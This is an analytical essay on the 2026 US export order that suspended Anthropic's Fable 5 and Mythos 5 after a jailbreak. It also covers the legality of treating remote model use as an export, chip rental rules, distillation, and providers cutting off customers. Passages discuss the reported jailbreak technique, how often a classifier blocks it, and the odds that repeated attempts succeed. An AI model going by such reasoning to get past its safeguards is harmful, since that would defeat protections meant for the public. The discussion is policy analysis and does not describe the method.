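On 13 June, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that officials were also motivated by a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The claim comes from one unnamed person. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it got in or how the White House found out. Anthropic said the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

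Lutnick's reference to Chinese military intelligence doesn't confirm the story, since a risk of future access would have been enough reason to mention it. The suspicion may also be connected to the South Korean telecommunications firm. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) later described government concern about partners too closely linked to China, reportedly meaning that firm. If so, the order was partly about a customer Anthropic had already cut off.

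### The settlement

Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington on Sunday 14 June. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that no one could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model, and by Tuesday the talks had stalled, according to Herrera and Nolan. The talks improved after Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick and other senior officials. People familiar with the talks said Amodei's hands-off role helped reduce friction, according to Fortune (2026).

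On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also allowed access for foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, which stayed offline. That makes sense if the government was relying on controlling who had access, because Mythos 5 had a short list of known customers, while anyone with an account could use Fable 5.

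Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. The company had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of working, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The real risk is probably much smaller, because near-identical prompts tend to fail together and a hundred blocked requests could draw attention to the account. Anthropic also says that anything the model reveals in the remaining cases isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

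This protection inconveniences ordinary programmers because the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When it flags one, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic hasn't said how often this happens.

Anthropic also promised to:

- give the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release;
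- report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, and share the new safeguards it builds in response;
- set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

These promises extend earlier work. Anthropic had nearly two years' experience testing models with US agencies, and it says the government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The penalty for falling short is new. In the letter lifting the controls, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

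Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on what it adds to existing tools, since weaker models could do the same work. It might score higher on how easily someone can turn it into an attack, because the prompts seem to have needed little skill. In June, officials had no agreed way to weigh those two measures against each other.

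### Questions from Congress

On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions and asked for a reply by 26 June. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026) lists them all. Commerce doesn't appear to have answered publicly. The closest it came was on 14 July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified to a different group of members at a budget hearing.

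| What the four members asked | What officials have said in public or to the press |
|---|---|
| Did Commerce follow the interagency and public notice process for emerging technologies? | Kessler: there was no interagency review, and none was required |
| What tests supported the decision, and who ran them? | Kessler pointed to Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| Do other models have the same capability? | An unnamed official: other models fall below the level of Mythos |
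| Did officials first ask Anthropic to act voluntarily? | Sacks: yes, and Amodei refused |
| What are the criteria for lifting the controls? | Lutnick cited safeguards and commitments but published no criteria |
| Will other developers receive such letters? | Kessler: BIS has "tools at our disposal" |

Kessler's first answer only partly addresses the House members' question. S&P Global reports that he was contrasting "is informed" letters with licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. The members had asked about a separate process that, they wrote, the law requires before the government identifies an emerging technology to control.

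His reference to CAISI is also awkward for the department. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that was their view of the old ones, the department's own specialists thought highly of safeguards that its secretary had found inadequate. But Anthropic doesn't say when the researchers reached this view, and they may have been judging the safeguards as a whole while counting Amazon's technique as one known weakness.

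When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about Jassy, Kessler declined to confirm that Jassy had raised concerns but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call". Kessler expected more rules to follow and pointed to an executive order of 2 June that lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before release. He said companies that ignored this route now knew that BIS could limit the spread of their models. In an August letter, five senators were still asking for the standards, legal authority and appeal process behind such restrictions (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

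### The customer who sued

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built it on Anthropic's models. On 23 June it sued the government in a federal court in Washington, DC, and asked the judge to set aside the order. It described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that it could never regain the competitive position it lost during the suspension, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

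Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order went beyond the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. Better identity checks could have let Anthropic keep serving their American colleagues, but the order would still have barred the Canadians.

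Anthropic didn't join Legion's case. When asked about the case, the company said it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly. Anthropic was negotiating with the defendants at the time, so it had a strong reason to stay out.

Legion dropped the suit about a week after filing it, once access had returned. Its law firm, Spencer Fane, confirmed the dismissal in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, where Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case "was never just about Legion". But Legion had got what it needed from the settlement, and the judge never decided whether Commerce had the power to issue the order. The next customer to sue will have to start from the beginning, and that case may also end without a ruling if the government lifts its order first.

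### What did the 18 days achieve?

If Anthropic's tests are right, the shutdown did little to keep this technique from attackers, because GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, which the order didn't cover, could find the same flaws. The shutdown could have prevented something worse if someone would otherwise have extended Amazon's method to reach abilities that only a Mythos-class model had, but no public evidence shows that anyone was close to doing so.

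The shutdown also stopped some people from looking for flaws. The Next Web reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access while it was evaluating the two models. Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5, which they had been using to repair their own software, and those outside the United States waited longer than the Americans on the list. On 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about expanding Mythos 5 to its international partners.

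The senators also wrote in their letter that shares in one Chinese AI lab, already on a US export blacklist, roughly doubled after the suspension. Investors may have expected customers to move to Chinese models, but the shares could have risen for other reasons, and the rise doesn't show that any customers moved.

The government got a fix for the reported technique and promises of earlier access to future models. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Commerce's spokesman cited the speed of the work and that Kessler called the restrictions a step toward government-wide standards. Bove (2026) is less impressed, judging in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the release of the models largely restored the situation from before the order, except that Anthropic works more closely with the government.

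Whether a shutdown was needed to get this much depends on what Amodei was asked on the morning of 12 June and what he refused. If he wouldn't fix the jailbreak at all, as Sacks says, the order probably made Anthropic build a classifier it would otherwise have left for later. If he refused only to withdraw the models within 90 minutes over a threat nobody had described to him, the two sides might have reached much the same settlement with Fable 5 still running. Anthropic could have sent more security-related requests to Opus 4.8 while it trained the new classifier. That would have been imperfect, since Amazon's technique got past the systems that would have had to detect those requests, but everyone else would have kept their access.

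## Does using a model remotely count as an export?

Using a model remotely probably does not count as an export under the rules in force in June 2026, although no court has decided the question. The Commerce Department's order treated a foreigner's use of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 as an export of the model, and Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented use of export control law. Much depends on whether a control covers the model's weights, particular answers, or any access to the running model. The legal case for controlling weights is much stronger than the case for controlling access.

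BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines two relevant kinds of export. One is "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". The other is the deemed export, which requires a release of technology or source code inside the country. "Technology" is, roughly, information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. The definition includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the word has been there since at least 1996, long before it could have referred to frontier AI models.

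The government therefore has to show that Anthropic shipped something abroad when the translation company in Lisbon sent a prompt, and that it released something when the Canadian engineer in Seattle sent one.

### The weights

Copying a model's weights to a server in Frankfurt is an export on almost any reading. Giving the weights to the engineer in Seattle is probably a deemed export. Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest fit for export controls. Harvard Law Review doubts most of the government's case, but it also says access to the weights is probably a release of technology.

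The engineer's employer would have one decent counterargument, which is that deemed exports don't include object code, and weights resemble object code in that a machine runs them and people can't read them. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, even describes AI models as "software programs". But the same rule classified weights as technology and treated them as valuable because they hold the results of training, which a rival would find much harder to reproduce than the surrounding code.

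A control on weights wouldn't stop ordinary foreign users from using a model, but it might change where their requests are processed. According to the 2025 rule, American developers may need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. If Anthropic couldn't do that, the Lisbon company's prompts would travel to a data centre in the United States, and the company would get its drafts slightly later.

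### Particular answers

Some of a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology. The EAR cover certain equipment and software for conducting cyberattacks, and Rozenshtein writes that information necessary to develop or use those items arguably counts as technology even when a model writes it. Under this theory, if Fable 5 gave a foreign user detailed instructions for building such a tool, Anthropic would have exported them much as if one of its engineers had emailed them. The theory avoids the dispute over "release" because the user plainly receives the answer.

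This theory covers very few answers, though. A translated lease, for example, isn't necessary for developing anything on the control list, and published information is exempt, so a model that repeats a textbook usually exports nothing. The June letter didn't rely on this theory. It named the two models rather than any type of output, and it didn't identify the controlled items that the models could supposedly help someone build. Mayer Brown still thinks the letter can be read narrowly, as an attempt to address what these models could produce for an attacker rather than a claim over AI models in general.

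Rozenshtein expects that Commerce would have to defend a complete ban on answers to foreign users as a precaution against the few that contain controlled technology. Suppose a provider sends foreign users 100 million answers a day, and one in a million contains controlled technology. That makes 100 unlicensed exports a day, and a safety classifier that catches 99% of them leaves one. An official who believes that one answer could be a working cyberweapon might still want to stop everything. But the ban would block almost 100 million lawful answers to prevent one unlawful one, and its justification would depend on how well the safeguards worked, which Anthropic and the officials disagreed about. Harvard Law Review adds that answers nobody has asked for yet are at most potential access to technology, which BIS has said isn't a release.

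### Access to the running model

For years BIS told companies that remote use was not an export. In January 2009 it concluded that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took the same view of software hosted on a company's American server, provided foreign users couldn't download it and didn't receive code, controlled technology or a software licence key.

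Mayer Brown counts a third opinion, from 2011, and reports that all three were still on BIS's website after the June order. These opinions aren't regulations, and BIS can change its mind. But an agency normally has to explain why it is reversing a position that a whole industry relies on, and Lutnick seems simply to have assumed in his letter that BIS had the power. His second letter, on 26 June, relied on the same theory. It lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for approved organisations, and the wording quoted by Axios still uses the language of exports ("including deemed exports and reexports").

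BIS's earlier explanation of "release" also favours Anthropic. In a 2016 rule, BIS wrote that "merely seeing an item briefly" isn't necessarily a release and that theoretical access isn't one, because a release has to reveal the technology. A translator who reads a thousand drafts by Fable 5 learns almost nothing about how to build the model.

Harvard Law Review expects the government to cite distillation in response. A Chinese laboratory that collects millions of a model's answers and trains its own model on them can acquire some of the original's abilities without obtaining the weights, and Anthropic has often warned that laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. Distillation is a serious argument for controlling customers who send prompts in bulk, but a poor one for treating every prompt as an export, because the translator's drafts would do little to train another model.

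The EAR already deal with a similar problem in ordinary software. A skilled programmer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet giving object code to a foreign person in the United States is not a deemed export. Harvard Law Review questions why the possibility of distillation should count if that possibility doesn't. The comparison helps only with users inside the United States, since sending object code to Lisbon is an ordinary export. In the Lisbon case, the government's more basic difficulty is that no copy of the model goes there in any form.

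The government may have a better argument in a paragraph of the EAR from December 2024. It requires a software key that lets someone use a program to have the same authorisation as the program itself. If BIS later imposes a licence requirement on the program, new keys need a licence too. An API key also lets a customer use software, so a government lawyer could argue that Anthropic exported a software key each time it gave an API key to a foreign customer.

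The paragraph seems to be meant for a different situation, in which a customer receives a program and needs a key to run it or renew the licence. Applying it to API keys could also cover much of the password-protected online software that companies sell, which would contradict the three opinions on BIS's website. Still, the argument has some support, because BIS used to make an exception for users who receive a licence key.

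Anthropic might also have relied on an exemption for software that a company has widely disseminated. Harvard Law Review calls this argument plausible. The exemption would fit Fable 5 better than Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. The government could reply that three days of sales in supported countries don't amount to wide dissemination. But that reply would expose a problem in the government's position, whether the controlled item is the weights, which Anthropic never sent to its users, or access, which it was already selling to the public.

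### The military-intelligence rule

One of the two legal powers Lutnick cited was section 744.22 of the EAR, which restricts exports that might help military intelligence services in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and several embargoed countries. Under paragraph (b), BIS can tell a company that "specific exports" of any item subject to the EAR need a licence because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach such a service.

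BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* defines military-intelligence end users and end uses narrowly. An "end user" is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation belonging to a country's armed forces or national guard. Other government intelligence agencies come under a different section. An "end use" must involve developing, operating or maintaining certain weapons and military items. The government needs to prove only one of the two, so the section could apply if a Chinese military intelligence unit obtained Fable 5, even if the unit used the model only to translate newspapers.

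Mayer Brown thinks press reports about the models' hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but it sees no precedent for using that finding to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. That requirement covers the translation company in Lisbon and the engineer in Seattle, though neither is a military intelligence service.

The government could reply that the section covers diversion as well as direct sales, and the named services "wherever located". The argument is plausible, since a reseller with accounts in Portugal could sell access to a military unit in Beijing. But almost any customer could pass on almost any item. If that possibility were enough, BIS could use this section to require a licence for any export to any country, and the list of named countries would hardly matter.

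The section's licensing policy also suits a narrower group of customers. BIS reviews applications under it with a presumption of denial, which makes sense for an exporter who wants to supply Russian military intelligence. But unless Lutnick's letter set a more generous standard, an application to serve a Portuguese translation company would have faced the same presumption.

### The power over emerging technologies

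The other power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lets the Commerce Secretary control emerging technologies essential to national security, including through interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". That phrase describes an "is informed" letter almost exactly, so Congress clearly expected Commerce to use such letters for these technologies.

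The doubt is about what must happen before the power can be used. The U.S. Code applies it to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which requires a process involving Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies, with a period for public notice and comment. The agencies must consider how the technology is developing abroad, how controls might affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread.

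Kessler told Congress that "is informed" letters need no interagency review, S&P Global reported. That is a reasonable account of section 744.22, which mentions no such review, but it doesn't explain how the two models came to be "identified" under the 2018 law. Commerce could argue that interim controls exist for emergencies and would be useless if officials had to wait for public comments. But the agencies could identify a class of models in advance, and the Secretary could then act quickly against a particular company. If they had done this for models with advanced hacking abilities, Lutnick's letter would have had a much stronger legal basis. They would also have had to consider whether restricting one company would achieve much while rival models had some of the same abilities.

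The 2018 law also gives customers an argument that the Harvard Law Review essay overlooks. This part of the law forbids the Secretary to control any technology "described in section 1702(b)", and that section contains the Berman Amendment, which exempts informational materials from sanctions. The essay treats the amendment as a limit that the export rules lack. The claim that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials is therefore stronger against this half of the order than the essay suggests, though a court would still have to accept it.

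Mayer Brown suggests that in future cases BIS could identify the technical features that make a model dangerous and publish them under 0Y521, its category for items under temporary control. Every developer would then know whether its next model was likely to need a licence.

### What happened to the category for model weights?

BIS already had a control-list entry (ECCN) for model weights, 4E091, which the AI Diffusion Rule created in January 2025. It covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Training a model at that limit would take about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips three months, if each ran at 40% of its top speed, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

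Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Rozenshtein writes that President Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office, and Harvard Law Review says BIS rescinded it in May 2025. Mayer Brown refers only to a policy of non-enforcement, which is more accurate. As of 7 August 2026, *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* in the eCFR, the official online text of the regulations, still referred to "AI Model Weights specified by ECCN 4E091". BIS didn't formally rescind the rule until November. The category was therefore still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, but BIS had said it would not enforce it.

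Reviving the category would not have given Lutnick what he wanted, because customers abroad could still have sent prompts. Its exceptions also allowed companies headquartered in certain partner countries to receive weights if they kept them in secure facilities outside China and other restricted places. The administration had complained that the Biden-era rule "stifled American innovation", but its own June letter cut off far more people than the category would have.

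BIS removed the category on 19 November 2026, so the control list no longer has an entry written for model weights. Weights can still be subject to the EAR if their developer hasn't published them. BIS can also still send an "is informed" letter, because section 744.22 applies to any item subject to the EAR, listed or not.

### The November rule on rented chips

The same November rule added section 744.24, which covers a different kind of remote access. Chinese companies can't freely buy the most advanced American chips, but they could rent them in other countries. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes this as a loophole and names Megaspeed International, a data centre company with an office in Singapore, as one firm suspected of selling such access. The AI Diffusion Rule had only partly addressed the problem, by directing cloud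 companies to treat renting out computing power to train a 4E091 model for certain foreign-headquartered companies as a warning sign (excerpted in BIS, *AI Diffusion Rule*).

The new section requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that the exporter knows will supply a large amount of computing power to companies from China and the other restricted places. A subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent company is Chinese.

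"Large" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

This limit is low for frontier AI. At 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The same chips could still adapt an existing model or run one for many users, and BIS says it is concerned about running advanced models as well as training them.

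Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule adds together data centres that are networked to work as one, so two linked centres that each rent 400 H100s to the same Chinese company would exceed the limit, although neither would alone. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving its chips. Centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or risk losing access to further exports. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products on a shopping site or videos on a social network.

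None of this applies to someone typing questions into a chatbot. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS describes the rule's subject as access to "chips and servers". A chatbot subscriber gets only answers, while a company that rents 800 H100s can decide what program they run and train its own model on them.

The way BIS wrote the rule is also some evidence against its position in June. BIS attached the licence requirement to the physical chip and made it depend on who would later use that chip, rather than declaring that renting a chip remotely is an export. If remote use were already an export, BIS would hardly have needed this indirect method. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old exemption for cloud computing without fully overturning it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because BIS may have preferred a safer legal route.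 Morrison Foerster also calls the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies "contestable".

This method wouldn't work as well for a model hosted in Virginia, because no chip leaves the country and BIS would have no physical export to attach conditions to.

### A bill on remote access and a suspended ownership rule

Congress could settle much of the dispute by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it was still pending on 30 June, according to Mayer Brown. The firm takes the bill as a sign that BIS currently lacks this power, and Rozenshtein draws a similar inference from the House vote. The inference is fair but not strong, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency may already have, and courts usually give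 little weight to bills that haven't become law.

The act wouldn't make every foreign subscription illegal. BIS would still have to decide which models to control, for whom and where.

If access did count as an export, a customer's ownership would matter more too. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive many American items. In September 2025, its Affiliates Rule extended these restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. BIS suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension to 10 January 2027.

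Suppose the Shenzhen group that bought 60% of the Lisbon translation company is on the list. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, the group's listing doesn't automatically cover the Lisbon firm. If the rule returns, a seller of advanced chips will have to treat the firm much like its owner. An AI provider would have to do the same only if its service counted as an export. Anthropic, however, already refuses majority-Chinese-owned companies under its own terms.

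### Did export controls contain encryption?

Officials have tried to keep software from foreigners before. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and investigated Phil Zimmermann over the spread of his email encryption program. By 1996 the Clinton administration had moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's controls. Cody's *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues from this history that governments can't contain published mathematics. The essay also cites a 2013 international agreement to control "intrusion software", which was worded so broadly that it covered ordinary security testing. The Commerce Department withdrew its proposed rule to implement the agreement after researchers and companies objected.

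Some odd traces of the encryption controls survive in the EAR, which cover encryption source code on a disk but not the same code in a printed book. Making certain encryption software available for foreigners to download counts as an export unless the publisher takes adequate precautions. For some products, the publisher can check whether the downloader's internet address belongs to a foreign government, give notice of the export rules, and ask the downloader to confirm that the software isn't for government use. Anthropic had no such option in June. These provisions also show that BIS can regulate making software available over the internet when it wants to, and it wrote this rule for downloads.

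Cody argues that AI models will escape control as encryption did, because a trained model is a file that someone can send in seconds, whereas chips are heavy and come from a few manufacturers. This is right about open-weight models and stolen weights, but wrong about a hosted model whose weights stay secret. Zimmermann's encryption program spread because people had copies of it. People could use Fable 5 without a copy, and Anthropic withdrew it worldwide in one evening.

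The order was less effective at containing the model's abilities, because other developers' models had some of the same ones. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, writes that strict American controls on encryption and other technologies encouraged buyers to find other suppliers. He thinks controlling too little is also dangerous, because exports to friendly countries eventually reach hostile ones.

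## When do AI companies cut off customers by their own choice?

AI companies regularly turn away customers they could lawfully serve. Many are Chinese companies or rival developers, and a common worry is that they will use one model to build another. Anthropic never cut off the US military, but in 2026 officials argued that the company could disable its Claude models in wartime and excluded it from the military's supply chain. Two courts have since ruled on the exclusion, with different results.

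### From Chinese users to Chinese owners

In June 2024 OpenAI emailed developers in China to say that from 9 July it would block API traffic from places it didn't support. China had never been on its list of supported countries, so OpenAI was starting to enforce an existing rule. It gave little explanation. Chinese AI companies offered the affected developers free credit and help with switching. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that the absence of OpenAI's products has spurred the growth of Chinese models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu.

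OpenAI's block depended on where a request came from. Anthropic's September 2025 rule went further by also excluding majority-Chinese-owned companies based elsewhere. The rule covers any ownership structure that gives an unsupported region control, so a firm with a 45% Chinese owner could lose access if that owner controls it.

Anthropic worried that Chinese authorities could pressure such companies, and that a subsidiary abroad could use Claude to build products that end up with the military. Partly for commercial reasons, it also worried that these companies could use Claude to improve their own models and then compete worldwide with American developers.

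Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called Anthropic's ban the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China. It was the first limit based on ownership, but OpenAI had blocked sales based on location a year earlier. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's annualized revenue was then about $5 billion, so a loss of $200 million would have been 4%. That is a significant loss, but a fast-growing company could replace it within weeks. Later changes, such as the 2026 identity checks, have mostly concerned enforcement.

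### Distillation

A developer can distil a rival's model by training its own model on the rival model's answers. It usually chooses prompts in areas where its own model is weak, such as difficult programming tasks. Learning from worked solutions takes fewer resources than discovering them by trial and error, but the developer's model gains mainly the abilities needed to answer those prompts.

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which a busy programmer could produce in a few weeks. A provider that examined each account separately might therefore see nothing odd, so it has to look for links between accounts, such as shared payment details or hundreds of prompts that follow the same template.

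Most of the traffic came from MiniMax, with over 13 million exchanges. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 150,000, less than 1% of the total. These counts reflect how hard each company tried, but a small set of well-chosen solutions can improve a model more than millions of routine answers. Only the companies know how much their models improved. The same month, Google reported a campaign of similar size to DeepSeek's, with more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its Gemini models.

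On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies took up the complaint in a published advisory. They accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

Chinese officials had already replied, in talks with the United States in July, that distillation is a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). They are right, since developers often distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. No law forbids distillation as such. The objection is to distilling another company's models without permission and, in Anthropic's account, under false names. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models. But American developers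 are in an awkward position to complain, because they trained their own models on a great deal of writing without its authors' permission.

One US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have, while two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one cause among several. If the official is right, cutting off these companies could widen the American lead considerably; otherwise, the bans mostly inconvenience ordinary Chinese customers. The bans haven't stopped determined copiers, since all 24,000 accounts belonged to companies that Anthropic's rules already excluded.

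### Cutting off a rival

In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most direct access to several Claude models for Windsurf, an American company that makes a coding tool. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had given less than five days' notice. Windsurf had broken no published rule, but OpenAI was reportedly about to buy it. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for lasting partners.

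The sale to OpenAI fell through the next month. Cognition then bought what was left of Windsurf, and Claude returned to the product. Windsurf's customers had therefore lost a service because of a sale that never happened. Customers with their own Anthropic API keys could keep using Claude inside the tool, so the cutoff most affected those who relied on Windsurf to buy access for them.

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in late July 2025. It told WIRED that OpenAI's technical staff had been using its coding tools shortly before the launch of GPT-5, in breach of the ban on building competing products. OpenAI replied that testing rival models is standard in the industry and helps to improve safety, and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarks and safety tests. Outside testers can find faults that a developer has missed,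 but this exception leaves Anthropic to decide which of a competitor's requests count as testing.

A provider can also withhold its best model from certain work without closing any account. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in a 319-page safety document that the model would silently pass some requests about advanced AI development to a weaker one. A researcher could have spent days working on code without knowing that the weaker model had written it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic apologised within days and promised to make every such switch visible. Anthropic kept the restriction, citing its terms and a wish to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips.

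Anthropic said this would not affect the vast majority of coding and machine learning work. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, objected to the principle, arguing that if the aim is to slow down AI that improves AI, the company with the best model should stop using it for that purpose and let everyone else have it. His proposal would keep the leader from pulling further ahead, but it would also help the foreign developers Anthropic wants to exclude. A company is unlikely to accept it voluntarily because it would lose both its advantage and its control over who uses the model.

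Some companies never get access, as when Anthropic offered its first Mythos model only to invited organisations. Anthropic had a good safety reason, since a small group of known users is easier to monitor than millions of strangers. But the invited companies could repair their software with a tool that their competitors couldn't buy. A company that has never been a customer also has no contract to enforce or account decision to appeal.

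### What the contracts allow

Providers write their terms so that they can cut off customers quickly. Anthropic's 2025 Commercial Terms let it end a business customer's contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. That might give the translation company in Lisbon enough time to test another model.

A suspension can come much faster. Anthropic may suspend a business customer if it reasonably believes that the customer is breaking its use restrictions, that someone is attacking the service or that the law forbids it to provide the service. It promises reasonable efforts to send written notice, but not necessarily beforehand, and it accepts no liability for what the customer loses in the meantime. To win in court, the Lisbon company would have to show that Anthropic's belief was unreasonable, and it would probably need Anthropic's internal records to do so.

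Individual subscribers have less protection. Under its consumer terms, Anthropic can close an account without notice or refund if it believes the user broke the rules. If it ends a subscription for another reason, it refunds the unused part.

OpenAI's Terms of Use, which cover individuals, let the company suspend or close an account for a breach, to comply with the law, or because someone's use could cause risk or harm to OpenAI or anyone else. The last ground is broad enough to cover conduct that no written rule mentions. Users may appeal to OpenAI's support team. OpenAI promises advance notice and a refund of unused prepayments if it discontinues a service.

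These appeals go to the company that made the decision. Neither company promises to keep an account open during an appeal, so even a successful one may come too late for a customer with a deadline.

### The Pentagon asks for "all lawful uses"

Large customers can negotiate better terms, as the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, had done. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and since 2025 the department has had its own version, Claude Gov. Claude Gov's terms permitted some work forbidden to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

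For two years, officials didn't treat these limits as a danger. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to drop every limit and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI surveillance could do when they wrote existing laws. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

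On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would either declare the company a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that could force it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

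Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised that ban on contractors. Hegseth also required Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage.

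The formal determination followed on 3 March, based on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Could Anthropic switch off Claude in wartime?

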